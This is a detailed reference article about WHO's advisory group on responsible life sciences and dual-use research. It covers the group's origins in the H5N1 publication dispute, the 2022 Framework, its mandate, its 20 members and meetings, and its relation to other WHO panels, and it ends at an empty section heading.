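# WHO's advisory group on dual-use research (TAG-RULS DUR): founding, mandate and membership

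## How WHO came to set up the group

TAG-RULS DUR is a technical advisory group of the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. Its 20 members, all outside experts, advise WHO on biological research that could lead to accidents or be misused. The second part of the abbreviation stands for "Responsible Use of the Life Sciences and Dual-Use Research". WHO called for candidates in 2023, and the group first met on 24 January 2024. WHO usually gets outside specialist advice through technical advisory groups. The advice is not binding on WHO or its Member States.

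Between 2020 and 2022, WHO consulted scientists, funders and publishers and wrote general guidance on risky research. It recruited the group only after publishing that guidance, to help countries and institutions use it.

### The terms, and the bird flu dispute

Dual-use research is done for a beneficial purpose but produces knowledge, methods or products that someone could also use to cause harm. The best-known example is research on H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it does infect. Two teams had studied how the virus might come to spread between mammals, knowledge that would help health agencies recognize a dangerous strain in nature. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details another laboratory would need to repeat the work. Other scientists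 objected that those tracking the virus needed the full results. WHO held a technical consultation on the question in February 2012. The board changed its advice in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full that year.

Few people on either side thought all biology needed this kind of scrutiny. The research that does need it is called "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), meaning dual-use research whose misuse could readily cause serious harm. The US and WHO definitions differ in emphasis, but the H5N1 studies meet both. The US definition, which Salloch (2018) quotes and adopts in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, covers work that someone could misapply "to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences". The definition in WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) (the 2022 Framework), which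 the group now supports, focuses on how easily someone could use the work to cause harm, "with no, or only minor, modification".

The concerns about H5N1 included accidents as well as deliberate misuse. A laboratory worker might catch the virus, or a sample might escape. Biorisk is a wider term for the risk of harm from biological research or materials, whether by accident, inadvertent misuse or deliberate misuse. Laboratory biosafety means the measures that prevent accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release, such as containment equipment and safe working practices. Laboratory biosecurity means the measures that prevent their theft, loss, misuse or deliberate release, such as limits on who can open the freezers. Neither does much about a published method, which can spread even if no virus leaves the building, so WHO treats the oversight of dual-use research as a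 separate task.

The last term, One Health, refers to an approach that treats the health of people, animals and ecosystems as connected. For example, the bird flu virus circulates in birds and can pass to mammals, including people.

These words do not mean the same thing everywhere. WHO points out that some languages have a single word for biosafety and biosecurity, and that in agriculture "biosecurity" usually refers to keeping out pests and diseases. WHO also changed its own definition of biorisk in 2022. In May, WHO's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022) included naturally occurring disease in the definition. By September, WHO had dropped natural outbreaks and kept accidents and misuse. The change matters because the group works on risks arising from the life sciences, not on epidemic response in general.

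### Consultations and working groups, 2020–2022

WHO had worked on the subject on and off since 1970, when it published a report on the health aspects of chemical and biological weapons. It published guidance on responsible life sciences research in 2010 and, after the H5N1 consultation, held an informal consultation on dual-use research of concern in 2013. The 2010 guidance dealt with infectious agents and toxins. WHO later explained that by the end of the decade this scope looked too narrow, because biology was converging with fields such as chemistry, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, which could create new risks.

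The more recent work began in 2020, when WHO's Science Division created a Global Health Foresight function. WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* describes the function as a way to help Member States build horizon-scanning (the systematic search for early signs of change) into their health planning. Its purpose was broader than dual-use research, but its work soon included the subject. In a 2021 horizon scan on dual-use concerns, an international group of experts picked out 15 issues they thought deserved close attention.

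Also in 2020, the division held three dialogues on dual-use research, with science academies and councils on 6 July, editors and publishers on 28 July, and research donors on 1 December. WHO had therefore spoken with several of the groups whose cooperation it would need before it held consultations on the Framework itself in 2021.

A first consultative meeting followed on 11 March 2021, to settle the scope, terminology and main elements of a global framework. In May WHO set up three expert working groups, one on values and principles, one on tools and mechanisms for governance, and one on awareness-raising, education and capacity-building. The groups met about 25 times between June and August, and on 7 September they reported to a second consultative meeting, which 47 experts attended.

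According to WHO's notice of that meeting (2021), the group on values had drawn up a list of nine values and principles, which the participants adopted. The group on tools identified a widespread lack of awareness among the more than 3 million scientists working worldwide, along with weak policies at institutional, national and international level. The education group drew 13 lessons from past training efforts, one of which was that most people in the life sciences did not see dual use as an immediate priority.

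WHO credits all five working groups in the Framework, but its earlier documents list fewer. The September 2021 notice lists the original three. After that month's meeting, WHO added a fourth group to write a glossary and merge the work of the first three. This group was active from October 2021 to January 2022 and produced the May 2022 summary, which lists four groups. The fifth group worked from November 2021 to January 2022 on scenarios for testing the draft framework. The summary leaves it out, presumably because the scenarios were not part of what it summarized.

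In February 2022 WHO posted a draft of the Framework for three weeks of public comment, then sent it to outside reviewers. The summary report came out in May with eight recommendations. Three were for WHO itself: to endorse and promote the values and principles, to raise awareness of biorisk management, and to support the development of governance tools. A fourth was for Member States to introduce and enforce comprehensive policies. The remaining four concerned academic institutions, research institutions and funders, publishers, and individual scientists. None of the eight, as worded in the executive summary, calls for a standing advisory group, an idea that became public only later.

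### The 2022 Framework

WHO published the Framework on 13 September 2022, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *WHO issues new guidance to safely benefit from innovations in life sciences*. WHO calls the Framework the first global, technical and normative framework of its kind. It is normative in the sense that it sets out good practice, but it creates no legal duties, and WHO says the Framework is not meant to be prescriptive or to set specific standards.

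The guidance covers biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. WHO argues that they should be handled together because the same piece of work can raise all three kinds of problem, as the H5N1 studies did. It found that many countries regulate biosafety by statute and several have laws on biosecurity, but few have legislation or regulation explicitly about dual use.

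Most of the practical content is in checklists built around six steps: collecting information on risks and benefits, settling the values and goals, identifying who has a stake, choosing the tools, putting them in place, and reviewing the results. WHO's requests vary by audience.

Governments are ultimately responsible for defining standards. WHO's checklist for them covers whether a country has laws, regulations or guidelines on each pillar, which body enforces them, and whether the country keeps an inventory of its dual-use research and of its stored pathogens and toxins. WHO also warns governments against relying on fixed lists of dangerous agents or techniques, because such lists quickly go out of date. One tool it describes is an expert advisory body, such as the US board from the H5N1 dispute or a French council created in 2015. WHO set up a similar body of its own a year after publishing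 this guidance.

Research institutions are responsible for checking their own scientists' work. WHO wants them to decide whether they agree with a researcher's risk assessment instead of just filing it, and to have a biosafety officer or a committee that oversees proposed projects. It also asks them for a confidential and fair way to report unsafe or unethical research that protects both the person accused and the person who complains.

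Before work starts, funding bodies can ask about safety, security and dual use on the application form, and can make a grant conditional on the applicant having considered less risky ways to reach the same result. WHO also suggests that funders consider reviewing existing grants when a scientist or institution has failed to control biorisks. In its checklist for funders, WHO asks whether they have a system to protect the careers of researchers who have fewer publications because they held back results for fear of misuse.

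WHO asks publishers and editors to screen manuscripts for material that others could foreseeably misuse and, where necessary, to change a paper or not publish it in full. Of WHO's requests, this is the closest to the H5N1 dispute. WHO softened its language during 2022. In the May summary, it wrote that where an assessment finds a safety or security threat, wide dissemination "should be curtailed". In the table of values in the September text, it wrote that such findings arise only "on rare occasions" and that a decision to limit publication may follow. The later wording leaves more room for the view, held by those who wanted the H5N1 papers published in full, that openness is itself a protection.

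Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, helped fund the development and production of the Framework. The acknowledgement covers only that document, and WHO's public description of the advisory group does not name a funder, so these sources do not show whether Canada also funds the group.

### From guidance to a standing group

WHO still needed expert advice after it published the Framework. It had deliberately written the guidance in general terms because countries start from very different points, so someone would have to adapt it to each setting. It had also promised to produce more specific toolkits, and to look at the evidence and review the Framework three to five years after publication, between 2025 and 2027. The working groups that might have advised on this work had finished in January 2022.

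WHO began the follow-up before it set up the group, holding a workshop in Nairobi for its African Region on 24 and 25 January 2023. The aims listed in WHO's *Regional workshop to operationalize the global guidance framework* included testing the six-step approach and the checklist for national governments, and finding out what further toolkits or regional guidance countries needed.

WHO called for experts later in 2023, with a deadline of 1 September. The InterAcademy Partnership (2023), a global network of science academies that had taken part in the earlier consultations, circulated the call to its contacts. According to the call, WHO wanted technical advice on how its Secretariat, meaning WHO's own staff, helps Member States and others to use the life sciences responsibly, reduce biorisks and govern dual-use research. WHO sought people from diverse fields and appointed 20 members for two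 years.

TAG-RULS DUR is separate from the expert working groups of 2021, although at least four of its members had served on them: Halima Benbouza, Anita Cicero, Zabta Khan Shinwari and David Ulaeto. Each working group spent a few months drafting guidance on a set theme. WHO appointed TAG-RULS DUR afterwards, through an open call, to support the use of the published guidance. The group therefore did not write the Framework, though some of its members helped to write it. It does contribute to follow-up material, such as a later question-and-answer supplement to the Framework in which WHO thanks the group.

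The group first met on 24 January 2024. WHO's official page, *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, lists a report of this inaugural meeting. WHO published the report on 3 April, before the group met in Geneva later that month. A photo caption in *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management* (Madad and Lentzos, 2024) describes the Geneva meeting as the group's first. The caption may mean the first meeting in person, since the title of the Geneva meeting's report includes the city, while the title of the January meeting's report gives no place.

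## What the group may do and who sits on it

WHO's terms of reference give the group four functions, all of which are to advise WHO. They give it no authority over anyone's research.

### The four functions

The group's broadest function is to make recommendations on biorisks, advances in the life sciences and the governance of dual-use research. One question in this area is how the 2022 Framework applies to biodefence. The Framework does not explicitly mention biodefence scientists, who work on protection against biological weapons, sometimes by studying the agents an attacker might use. In *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), a supplement to the Framework, WHO explains that the Framework's checklists and other tools apply equally to biodefence laboratories. The group advised on the supplement as a whole, so it is hard to know how much the group shaped this answer.

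The group also identifies gaps and recommends priorities, and it can do so without waiting for WHO to ask. The supplement describes one gap, the lack of an international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. Many journals screen manuscripts for dual-use problems, but not consistently. Publishers and editors had discussed the same problem with WHO on 30 September 2025. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, the report of that meeting, lists differing definitions, artificial intelligence and researchers' lack of awareness among the difficulties, and calls for more uniform methods of assessment.

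Its third function is to advise on WHO's project on the responsible use of the life sciences, through which WHO puts the Framework into practice. The project has included a trial of the Framework in Uganda. In February 2026 WHO was also offering an online course on dual-use research and preparing a tool for evaluating how biorisk measures work. According to a WHO notice for an undated meeting in Geneva, members were to discuss the project's current and upcoming activities and then give WHO independent advice.

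The last function is to advise on "a reporting mechanism" for biorisks and dual-use research, which the group may do only if WHO asks. The terms of reference do not define the phrase, which could cover a channel for laboratories to report accidents or a system for governments to report on their oversight. WHO has not publicly made such a request, and it does not explain why only this function depends on one. One possible reason is that a reporting mechanism could involve asking governments for sensitive information, and they would probably want to decide for themselves whether to have one.

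### Limits on its authority

The terms of reference do not allow the group to inspect a laboratory, approve or stop a project, demand documents, or bind WHO or governments. If a laboratory proposed to repeat the H5N1 experiments today, its institution, its funder and the national authorities would decide whether to allow it. The group could advise WHO on the risks, and WHO could then issue guidance or raise the matter with the government concerned.

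WHO says the group "supports WHO in advising" governments and others. WHO decides which advice to pass on, and in what form. Some other descriptions make the group's role sound more direct. According to King's College London's *King's expert leads advisory group set up to enhance global health security* (2024), the group will advise member states as well as WHO. Madad and Lentzos, who are both members, also describe it as advising both.

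### The unit that receives the advice

The terms of reference name one part of WHO, the Emerging Technologies, Research Prioritisation and Support unit (EPS), as a recipient of the group's recommendations. The project on responsible use also belongs to EPS. The acknowledgements in WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies*, a horizon scan that EPS organized, place the unit in the Research for Health Department. That department was part of the Science Division. WHO's brochure about the project, *Fostering the responsible use of the life sciences* (2023), names the division as the responsible team.

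WHO reorganized its headquarters in 2025, after the United States, its largest donor, withdrew. *WHO Chief Names New Team of Directors* (Fletcher, 2025) reported that WHO had cut its main programme divisions from ten to four and needed to reduce staff costs by 20–25%. In July Meg Doherty, who had led WHO's work on HIV, became director of a department of Science, Research, Evidence and Quality for Health. Both Fletcher's article and Devex's *WHO names new directors in ongoing restructure* place this department under the chief scientist. Sylvie Briand had replaced Jeremy Farrar as chief scientist. Farrar, who according to WHO held the post from 2023 to 2025, had moved to another division.

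The report of the September 2025 publishers' meeting lists "Science for Health" as the responsible team. Most likely, the work on dual-use research stayed under the chief scientist and moved into Doherty's department, and "Science for Health" is a short name for that department or a team within it. WHO does not appear to have announced what happened to EPS, and its website is inconsistent. In May 2026 the group's page still named EPS. In November 2026 WHO's public *Teams* list still included Research for Health but not Science for Health. A menu on WHO's *Case studies* page includes EPS, but also a team for the Zika emergency and an entry marked "OLD", so it is weak evidence that the unit still exists.

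If the EPS unit no longer exists, the terms of reference need updating, but the group's job is much the same because it advises WHO as a whole as well as the unit.

### How WHO chose the members

Selection began with the open call in 2023, which let professionals nominate themselves. WHO asks applicants to its advisory groups to explain why they qualify. In its *Call for Experts* (2024) for a panel on laboratory services, for example, WHO asked for a cover letter explaining how the applicant met the selection criteria.

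WHO sought expertise in biosafety and biosecurity, the oversight of dual-use research, and new areas of biology such as synthetic biology, genome editing and neuroscience. It also wanted expertise in the governance of emerging technologies, risk communication and disinformation, ethics, law, foresight, the evaluation of health security programmes, and One Health. It included "associated disciplines" as well, with artificial intelligence, chemistry and nanotechnologies as its three examples.

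WHO then considered the balance of expertise, geography and gender, asking only for an "adequate distribution" and setting no quotas. The people it chose filled in a declaration of interests, and WHO staff checked each form for real, potential or apparent conflicts. WHO presumably also published their names and short biographies for public comment, since *Public notice and comment* for a panel on innovation in public health attributes this step to WHO's rules and practices.

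WHO may end a member's two-year appointment at any time if WHO's interest requires it, without having to show that the member did anything wrong. It may also appoint a replacement.

### The 20 members

The chair is Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, where she holds a joint appointment in the departments of war studies and of global health and social medicine. The university announced her appointment as chair on 19 February 2024, almost four weeks after the group first met. A May 2026 copy of WHO's page has no name under the heading for the chair, but this may be a fault in the page, as no source reports a change of chair. The vice-chair is Donald Ibe Ofili of Nigeria's Medical Laboratory Science Council.

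WHO says the group has 20 members. King's College London says it has 19, perhaps because it left out the chair. The Belfer Center's *Syra Madad Named to World Health Organization Technical Advisory Group* supports WHO's figure, since it describes Madad as joining 19 others.

The table gives the posts WHO lists, except for the chair's, and some are out of date. By May 2024, for example, Madad had become chief biopreparedness officer at the same hospital system. Each person's main field is based on their post or, where the post does not make it clear, on the subject they are best known for.

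| Member | Post | Country of institution | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filippa Lentzos (chair) | Reader in Science and International Security, King's College London | United Kingdom | International security |
| Donald Ibe Ofili (vice-chair) | Director and deputy registrar, Medical Laboratory Science Council of Nigeria | Nigeria | Laboratory regulation |
| Ali Asy | Professor and biosafety adviser, Animal Health Research Institute | Egypt | Biosafety |
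| Lela Bakanidze | Key expert, regional secretariat for Central Asia of an EU initiative on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | None (regional post) | Security policy |
| Halima Benbouza | Director of science and technology, National Council for Scientific Research and Technologies | Algeria | Science policy |
| Stuart D. Blacksell | Senior principal research scientist, University of Oxford | United Kingdom | Biosafety |
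| Rik Bleijs | Head of the Biosecurity Office, National Institute of Public Health and the Environment | Netherlands | Biosecurity |
| Anita Cicero | Deputy director, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | United States | Health security policy |
| Maria J. Espona | Professor, Caucasus International University | Georgia | Arms control |
| Ken-Ichi Hanaki | Director of the biosafety research centre, National Institute of Infectious Diseases | Japan | Biosafety |
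| Diah Iskandriati | Chair of the biorisk committee, Primate Research Center, and lecturer, Bogor Agricultural University | Indonesia | Biorisk management |
| Bratati Kar | Manager for biotechnology, innovation and novel sciences, Government of Canada | Canada | Biotechnology assessment |
| Marc Lipsitch | Professor of epidemiology, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health | United States | Epidemiology |
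| Syra Madad | Senior director of the special pathogens programme, NYC Health + Hospitals | United States | Epidemic preparedness |
| Glenn Marsh | Principal research scientist, Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation | Australia | Virology |
| Maxwell Otim Onapa | Commissioner, Government of Uganda, and visiting professor, Busitema University | Uganda | Science policy |
| Dana Perkins | Independent consultant, formerly an expert supporting the UN Security Council's committee on weapons proliferation | None | Non-proliferation |
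| Zabta Khan Shinwari | Professor emeritus, Quaid-i-Azam University | Pakistan | Biotechnology |
| David Ulaeto | Principal scientist, Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | United Kingdom | Microbiology |
| Leifan Wang | Associate professor of international law, Tianjin University | China | International law |

The next table groups the members by WHO region, based on the country of their institution rather than their nationality. WHO's six regions do not always match the continents. For example, Algeria is in the African Region, while Egypt and Pakistan are in the Eastern Mediterranean Region.

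| WHO region | Members | Where their institutions are |
|---|---|---|
| African | 3 | Algeria, Nigeria, Uganda |
| Americas | 4 | United States (3), Canada |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 2 | Egypt, Pakistan |
| European | 6 | United Kingdom (3), Georgia, Netherlands, Central Asian regional post |
| South-East Asia | 1 at appointment, 0 since May 2025 | Indonesia, until it changed region |
| Western Pacific | 3 at appointment, 4 since May 2025 | Australia, China, Japan, and now Indonesia |
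| Not assigned | 1 | Independent consultant |

Several of these placements are debatable. Perkins has no institution to count, so she is not assigned to a region. Blacksell has an Oxford post but works in Bangkok, so a count by workplace would move him to South-East Asia. Espona teaches at a Georgian university but comes from Argentina. Indonesia moved from the South-East Asia Region to the Western Pacific in May 2025, which changed the regional totals even though the members stayed the same.

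WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India and Bangladesh, has the fewest members. It had only one even before Indonesia left the region. No member works at an institution in Latin America or the Caribbean, as all four in the Americas work in the United States or Canada. Half the group works in Europe or North America, counting Bakanidze's Central Asian post as European, as WHO does. Women appear to hold about half the seats, though WHO does not publish a breakdown by gender.

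Six members work mainly on laboratory biosafety, biosecurity or regulation (Ofili, Asy, Blacksell, Bleijs, Hanaki and Iskandriati), and six on security, law and policy (Lentzos, Bakanidze, Cicero, Espona, Perkins and Wang). Benbouza, Kar and Onapa work on science policy or the assessment of new technology. Marsh, Shinwari and Ulaeto are laboratory scientists by background, and Lipsitch and Madad work on epidemics. This grouping leaves out some of the members' expertise. For instance, Madad also works on science communication, and Asy's institute deals with animal health, which is relevant to One Health.

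No member's main field is artificial intelligence, foresight or neuroscience. This does not break WHO's criteria, which give AI only as an example, and members who work on security may well know something about AI. Still, the gap is noticeable. King's College London mentioned generative AI in drug discovery when it announced the chair's appointment, and the September 2025 publishers' meeting concluded that reviewing dual-use research needs more expertise in emerging fields.

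### Members who work for governments

Members may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority. Yet nine of the 20 work for national governments or their agencies: Ofili, Asy, Benbouza, Bleijs, Hanaki, Kar, Marsh, Onapa and Ulaeto, whose employer is part of the British defence ministry. This count excludes jobs at public universities, Madad's job in a city-run hospital system and Bakanidze's EU post.

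Members may work for a government, but all members serve in a personal capacity, so Kar, for example, does not speak for Canada. They must tell WHO about any new interest that could create a real or apparent conflict. WHO can ask for a new declaration before a meeting or other activity, and the member can then take part only if WHO finds no conflict.

These safeguards work better against interests that a person can write on a form, such as a consultancy or a grant, than against loyalty to an employer. A government scientist may know what the ministry thinks of a proposal without being instructed, and WHO depends largely on members to report their own conflicts. But much of the practical experience of overseeing risky research is inside governments. Without government employees, the group would lose the head of the Dutch biosecurity office and the director of a Japanese biosafety centre, and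 would know less about what national authorities can realistically do.

Members serve in a personal capacity, so the Americans did not have to leave when the United States withdrew from WHO. The group's page still listed Cicero, Lipsitch and Madad in May 2026.

### Whether the first term was renewed

WHO does not say exactly when the two-year appointments began. If they ran from the first meeting, they ended in January 2026. WHO thanked the group in the supplement of 5 February 2026, but the work it was thanked for could predate the end of the term. In May 2026 the group's page still listed the original members and the two-year term, with no mention of a renewal.

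WHO also does not appear to have issued a new call for experts for this group in 2025 or 2026, although it did for other panels. WHO's *Call for Experts* (2025) sought members for a group on health and security in April 2025, and WHO invited applications for its Science Council that November. WHO may have extended the original appointments without announcing it, or the term may have ended without WHO updating the page.

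## Meetings, working groups and published work

WHO set up the group in November 2023 and has published reports of five meetings, the last held in January 2025. The main evidence of its work since then is a set of questions and answers from February 2026, in which WHO credits the group.

### The five meetings

The dates in the table come from WHO's page on the group. The gap is the time from the last day of each meeting to the publication of its report.

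| Meeting | Report published | Gap | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2024, online | 3 April 2024 | 10 weeks | Introductions and plans |
| 16–18 April 2024, Geneva | 26 September 2024 | 23 weeks | Included progress of the Uganda trial |
| 25 June 2024 | 17 November 2024 | 21 weeks | Included updates from four working groups |
| 30 October 2024 | 4 March 2025 | 18 weeks | Not given in WHO's list |
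| 22 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 16 weeks | Not given in WHO's list |

Eighteen of the 20 members attended the first meeting, according to a WHO summary quoted in the Pandora Report (2024), a biodefence newsletter. They introduced themselves, discussed WHO's current and future activities on dual-use research, and shared their views on the work ahead. According to the same summary, WHO established the group in November 2023. If the two-year appointments began then, they ended in November 2025, two months earlier than if they had begun at the first meeting.

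The essay by Madad and Lentzos confirms that the April meeting in Geneva was the group's first in person. Its photo caption gives the dates as 16–17 April, but the title of WHO's report includes one more day. On 16 April, members heard about Uganda's trial of the 2022 Framework. The trial's main round of workshops had just finished.

The June meeting was much shorter. It ran from 13:00 to 14:30, and most of the second half was for updates from the working groups.

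WHO lists the titles and dates of the October 2024 and January 2025 meetings, but not their subjects or recommendations. Based on the listed dates, the group met about every three months in its first year, apart from a longer gap between June and October.

The group's activity after January 2025 is less clear. In May 2026 its page listed no report of a later meeting. WHO had never taken more than 23 weeks to publish a report, so at that pace the report of any meeting held before late November 2025 should have appeared by then. The group may have stopped holding full meetings and worked through its smaller groups, or WHO may have stopped publishing the reports.

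The undated meeting in Geneva may have been a later one. WHO's notice, on a conference registration site used by the United Nations, describes a hybrid meeting at WHO's headquarters. Members were to exchange information on the work of related advisory groups, among other things. The notice could be for the April 2024 meeting, so it is not good evidence of a sixth meeting.

### How the group divides its work

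By June 2024 the group had four working groups. In the contents list of its report on that month's meeting, WHO (2024) names them as:

- science and technology advances
- operationalizing biorisk management
- capacity building, education and training
- oversight support

"Operationalizing" here most likely means turning the Framework's general advice into steps that a ministry or laboratory can follow. Oversight support presumably concerns the people and committees who review dual-use research.

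Two of the four groups cover education and tools for governance, which were also themes of the 2021 working groups. The 2021 group on values and principles has no obvious successor, probably because the Framework had already settled the values. The main addition is the group on scientific advances, which fits WHO's warning that fixed lists of dangerous agents and techniques soon go out of date.

The June meeting began with three open sessions, which took 50 minutes in total. The members then met in closed session for 40 minutes, the first 35 of which were for updates from the four working groups. WHO later published a brief summary of each group's update. The four summaries and the next steps together take up about two pages.

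Artificial intelligence would most naturally come up in the working group on science and technology advances, but the contents list of the June report does not show which technologies the group discussed.

WHO has raised AI in related documents. The report on the Uganda trial describes AI tools and biotechnology as advances that speed up the development of medicines but bring new risks of accidents and misuse. AI also came up at the September 2025 publishers' meeting. The 2026 questions and answers do not mention AI, although they open with the problem of science moving faster than regulation. None of these three documents sets out a group position on AI.

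### The 2026 questions and answers

The questions and answers are the best-documented case of the group's advice appearing in a publication. WHO published them on 5 February 2026 to supplement the Framework, mainly for people whose responsibilities the Framework covers only briefly. In a footnote, WHO thanks the whole group for its "input and advice" and singles out the working group on capacity building for its "leadership and contributions". This suggests that the working group did more than comment on a finished draft, although WHO issued the document in its own name.

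The working group already existed in June 2024, more than 19 months before the document came out. WHO does not say when drafting began or who wrote each answer.

The longest of the seven answers is about training the people who run laboratories, a subject close to the working group's own. WHO recommends that they learn the theory, practise the skills and rehearse emergencies in realistic simulations. It suggests including biorisk management in leadership courses and offering funding or recognition to those who keep studying. It also says institutions should provide money and staff, for example by appointing biosafety officers to advise laboratory heads and research teams. The advice is sensible but very general, as WHO sets no minimum amount of training and does not say how an institution would test whether a laboratory head is competent.

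In the answer for publishers and editors, WHO refers editors to the checklist in the Framework but does not propose an international standard to make their screening more consistent. It stresses that researchers should manage risks throughout a project and review their precautions when they get new data or unexpected results. The H5N1 dispute shows why this matters to journals, because the experiments were over by the time the two bird flu papers reached them and editors could control only how much to print.

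The answer on biodefence has the most new material. WHO confirms that the Framework's tools apply to biodefence laboratories and also recommends codes of ethics, citing the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines as an example. These guidelines for scientists have ten elements, including responsible conduct of research, the role of institutions and international cooperation. WHO also wants military academies and staff colleges, among others, to teach the Framework.

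According to WHO, using the Framework in this way can support the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Under the convention, countries exchange information on their biological activities to build confidence in each other. The resolution aims to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Dana Perkins, a member of the group, used to support the Security Council committee that oversees the resolution.

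The answer does not deal with secrecy, which is probably the hardest part of overseeing biodefence research. A university can ask outside scientists to review a worrying experiment, but a defence laboratory may not be able to describe the experiment to them. The six-step approach depends partly on identifying and consulting people with a stake in the work, and WHO does not explain how to do this when the work is classified.

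The other answers concern governments, research institutions, private companies, and the public and young people. They mostly repeat the Framework's main messages or point to existing material, including an online course.

### The course and the evaluation tool

The course is on the WHO Academy, WHO's online training platform. The InterAcademy Partnership describes it in *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*. The course takes about three hours, requires no previous knowledge and is available in several languages. Students learn what dual-use research is, how the Framework applies to it and how to reduce the risks, and then work through case studies. WHO designed it for a wide audience, including researchers, funders and policy-makers.

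The InterAcademy Partnership's description of the course does not mention the group. The 2026 document, which the group helped to prepare, recommends the course to governments and research institutions. This does not show that the group helped to design or review the course, but it may have done so, since one of its working groups covers training and its functions include advising on the whole project.

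There is even less evidence for the WHO Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool (BRIET). In February 2026, WHO listed it as "forthcoming" among the resources governments could use to strengthen their laws, regulations and guidelines. WHO does not connect the tool to the working group on operationalizing biorisk management, though that group would be an obvious source of advice on it.

### The Uganda trial

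The documents show more about the group's part in the Uganda trial, which tested whether the Framework was practical and relevant in a single country. According to WHO's *Uganda takes the lead* (2023), Uganda agreed to the trial as a result of the Nairobi workshop in January 2023, ten months before the group existed. The Office of the Prime Minister coordinated the work with WHO's support. Global Affairs Canada, which had also helped fund the Framework, paid for the trial.

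The trial began in October 2023 with a survey of 36 organizations, including government agencies, universities, healthcare providers and companies. WHO and the Office of the Prime Minister jointly published the results in *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024). Four in five organizations did not know the Framework. Most had biosafety officers and basic protections such as containment and controlled access, but more than half reported little understanding of dual-use research.

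Even so, 83% thought they were working on projects that counted as dual-use research. This figure is hard to interpret because the questionnaire asked about the narrower "dual-use research of concern", while the report gives the result for dual-use research in general, and many of the respondents were new to both terms. The organizers had also chosen the 36 organizations deliberately rather than at random, so the percentages do not describe Ugandan research as a whole. The survey is better evidence that people were unfamiliar with the subject than of how much risky work was going on.

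Three workshops followed, one in November 2023 and two in March 2024, with 160 participants in total. The participants found that Uganda lacked laws and policies for monitoring dual-use research. They produced a plan for adapting the Framework to the country, and the science minister agreed that her ministry would lead this work. One idea was to make WHO's short awareness course on dual-use research a condition for approving research proposals. The trial stopped well before that point because its budget covered only introducing the Framework and raising awareness of it.

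The group heard about the trial in Geneva a month after the last workshop, when it could comment on the results and advise on what to do next but could no longer change the survey or the workshops. Uganda also presented the trial in June 2024 to an international working group on biosafety culture, at a meeting hosted by two US government departments. WHO combines the points raised at the two meetings, so it is unclear which came from the group. They included whether the survey had covered enough kinds of people, such as students; how cultural differences affected the introduction of the Framework; and whether other countries would hold trials. The final report lists the difficulty of including everyone concerned, students among them, among the trial's challenges, which may be a response to the first point.

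Maxwell Otim Onapa, a member of the group, was also one of the 11 people who wrote the report. WHO lists him there under his post at Busitema University in Uganda, not as a member of the group. His involvement therefore does not make it the group's report, but it did give the group a member with first-hand knowledge of the trial.

### The publishers' meeting

By contrast, the overview of the September 2025 publishers' meeting does not mention the group. WHO brought together major journal publishers, editors and a publisher of preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The participants compared how they handle risky manuscripts. Some ask authors to declare possible dual-use concerns, and some send difficult cases to experts or more senior staff.

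They also discussed other routes to publication, which weaken any single journal's controls. An author whose paper one journal rejects as too dangerous can submit it to another or post it as a preprint. The call for more uniform assessment matters because strict screening at a few journals does little if the rest do not follow. They also concluded that publishers need to manage sensitive data and code better, since a paper with harmless text may come with dangerous files.

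The group may have known about the meeting or attended it, but neither the overview nor the questions and answers published four months later mention this.

### Transparency

In May 2024, a month after the Geneva meeting, Madad and Lentzos published their essay on the New York Academy of Sciences website. Lentzos chairs the group, but according to a note at the top, the views are the two authors' own and not those of the group, WHO or the academy.

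The essay argues that COVID-19 showed the need to rebuild trust in science, and that the way to do this is to be open about risk. It says scientists should be as open as possible about the purpose of dual-use research and its possible benefits and harms. It also says funders, publishers and institutions should help to give the public clear information, and governments should share what they learn and involve the communities that risky research might affect. The essay does not say where openness should stop, which is a significant gap because the H5N1 dispute was about that question, and the Framework accepts that publishers may sometimes have to withhold details.

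The essay is about research and its governance in general and was not meant as a standard for the group, but the group is part of that governance, so the comparison is fair. WHO publishes the members' names and posts, the group's functions and the reports of five meetings. The June 2024 report includes an agenda and a list of participants. The group's page explains how WHO checks members for conflicts of interest but does not list the interests they declared, and there is no public account of any meeting after January 2025.

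Members can criticize a government or a draft more freely in a closed session, and publishing a detailed discussion of how someone might misuse an experiment could be dangerous. These are good reasons for closed sessions, but they are a weaker explanation for the lack of recent reports, since a list of dates and topics would reveal little.

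## How its remit relates to WHO's other advisory bodies

TAG-RULS DUR is one of several WHO panels that advise on dangerous pathogens or new biology. The table compares it with five others.

| Panel | Started | Main question | WHO unit that supports it | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG-RULS DUR | November 2023 | How can countries and institutions oversee research that could cause harm? | Emerging Technologies, Research Prioritisation and Support | 20 |
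| Technical Advisory Group on Biosafety (TAG-B) | 2022 | How can laboratories keep biological agents contained and secure? | Biosafety and Health Security Protection | 20 |
| Health-Security Interface Technical Advisory Group (HSI-TAG) | March 2019 | How should health agencies work with police, armed forces and other security bodies? | Probably Biosafety and Health Security Protection | Up to 20 |
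| Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) | August 2021 | Where do new pathogens come from, and how should scientists find out? | Not named in its terms of reference | Up to 25 |
| Science Council | April 2021 | Which scientific advances need WHO's attention? | Science Division | 21 |
| Technical Advisory Group on Genomics (TAG-G) | 2023 | How can more countries benefit from genomics? | Not named on its page | 14 |

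### Where the remits meet

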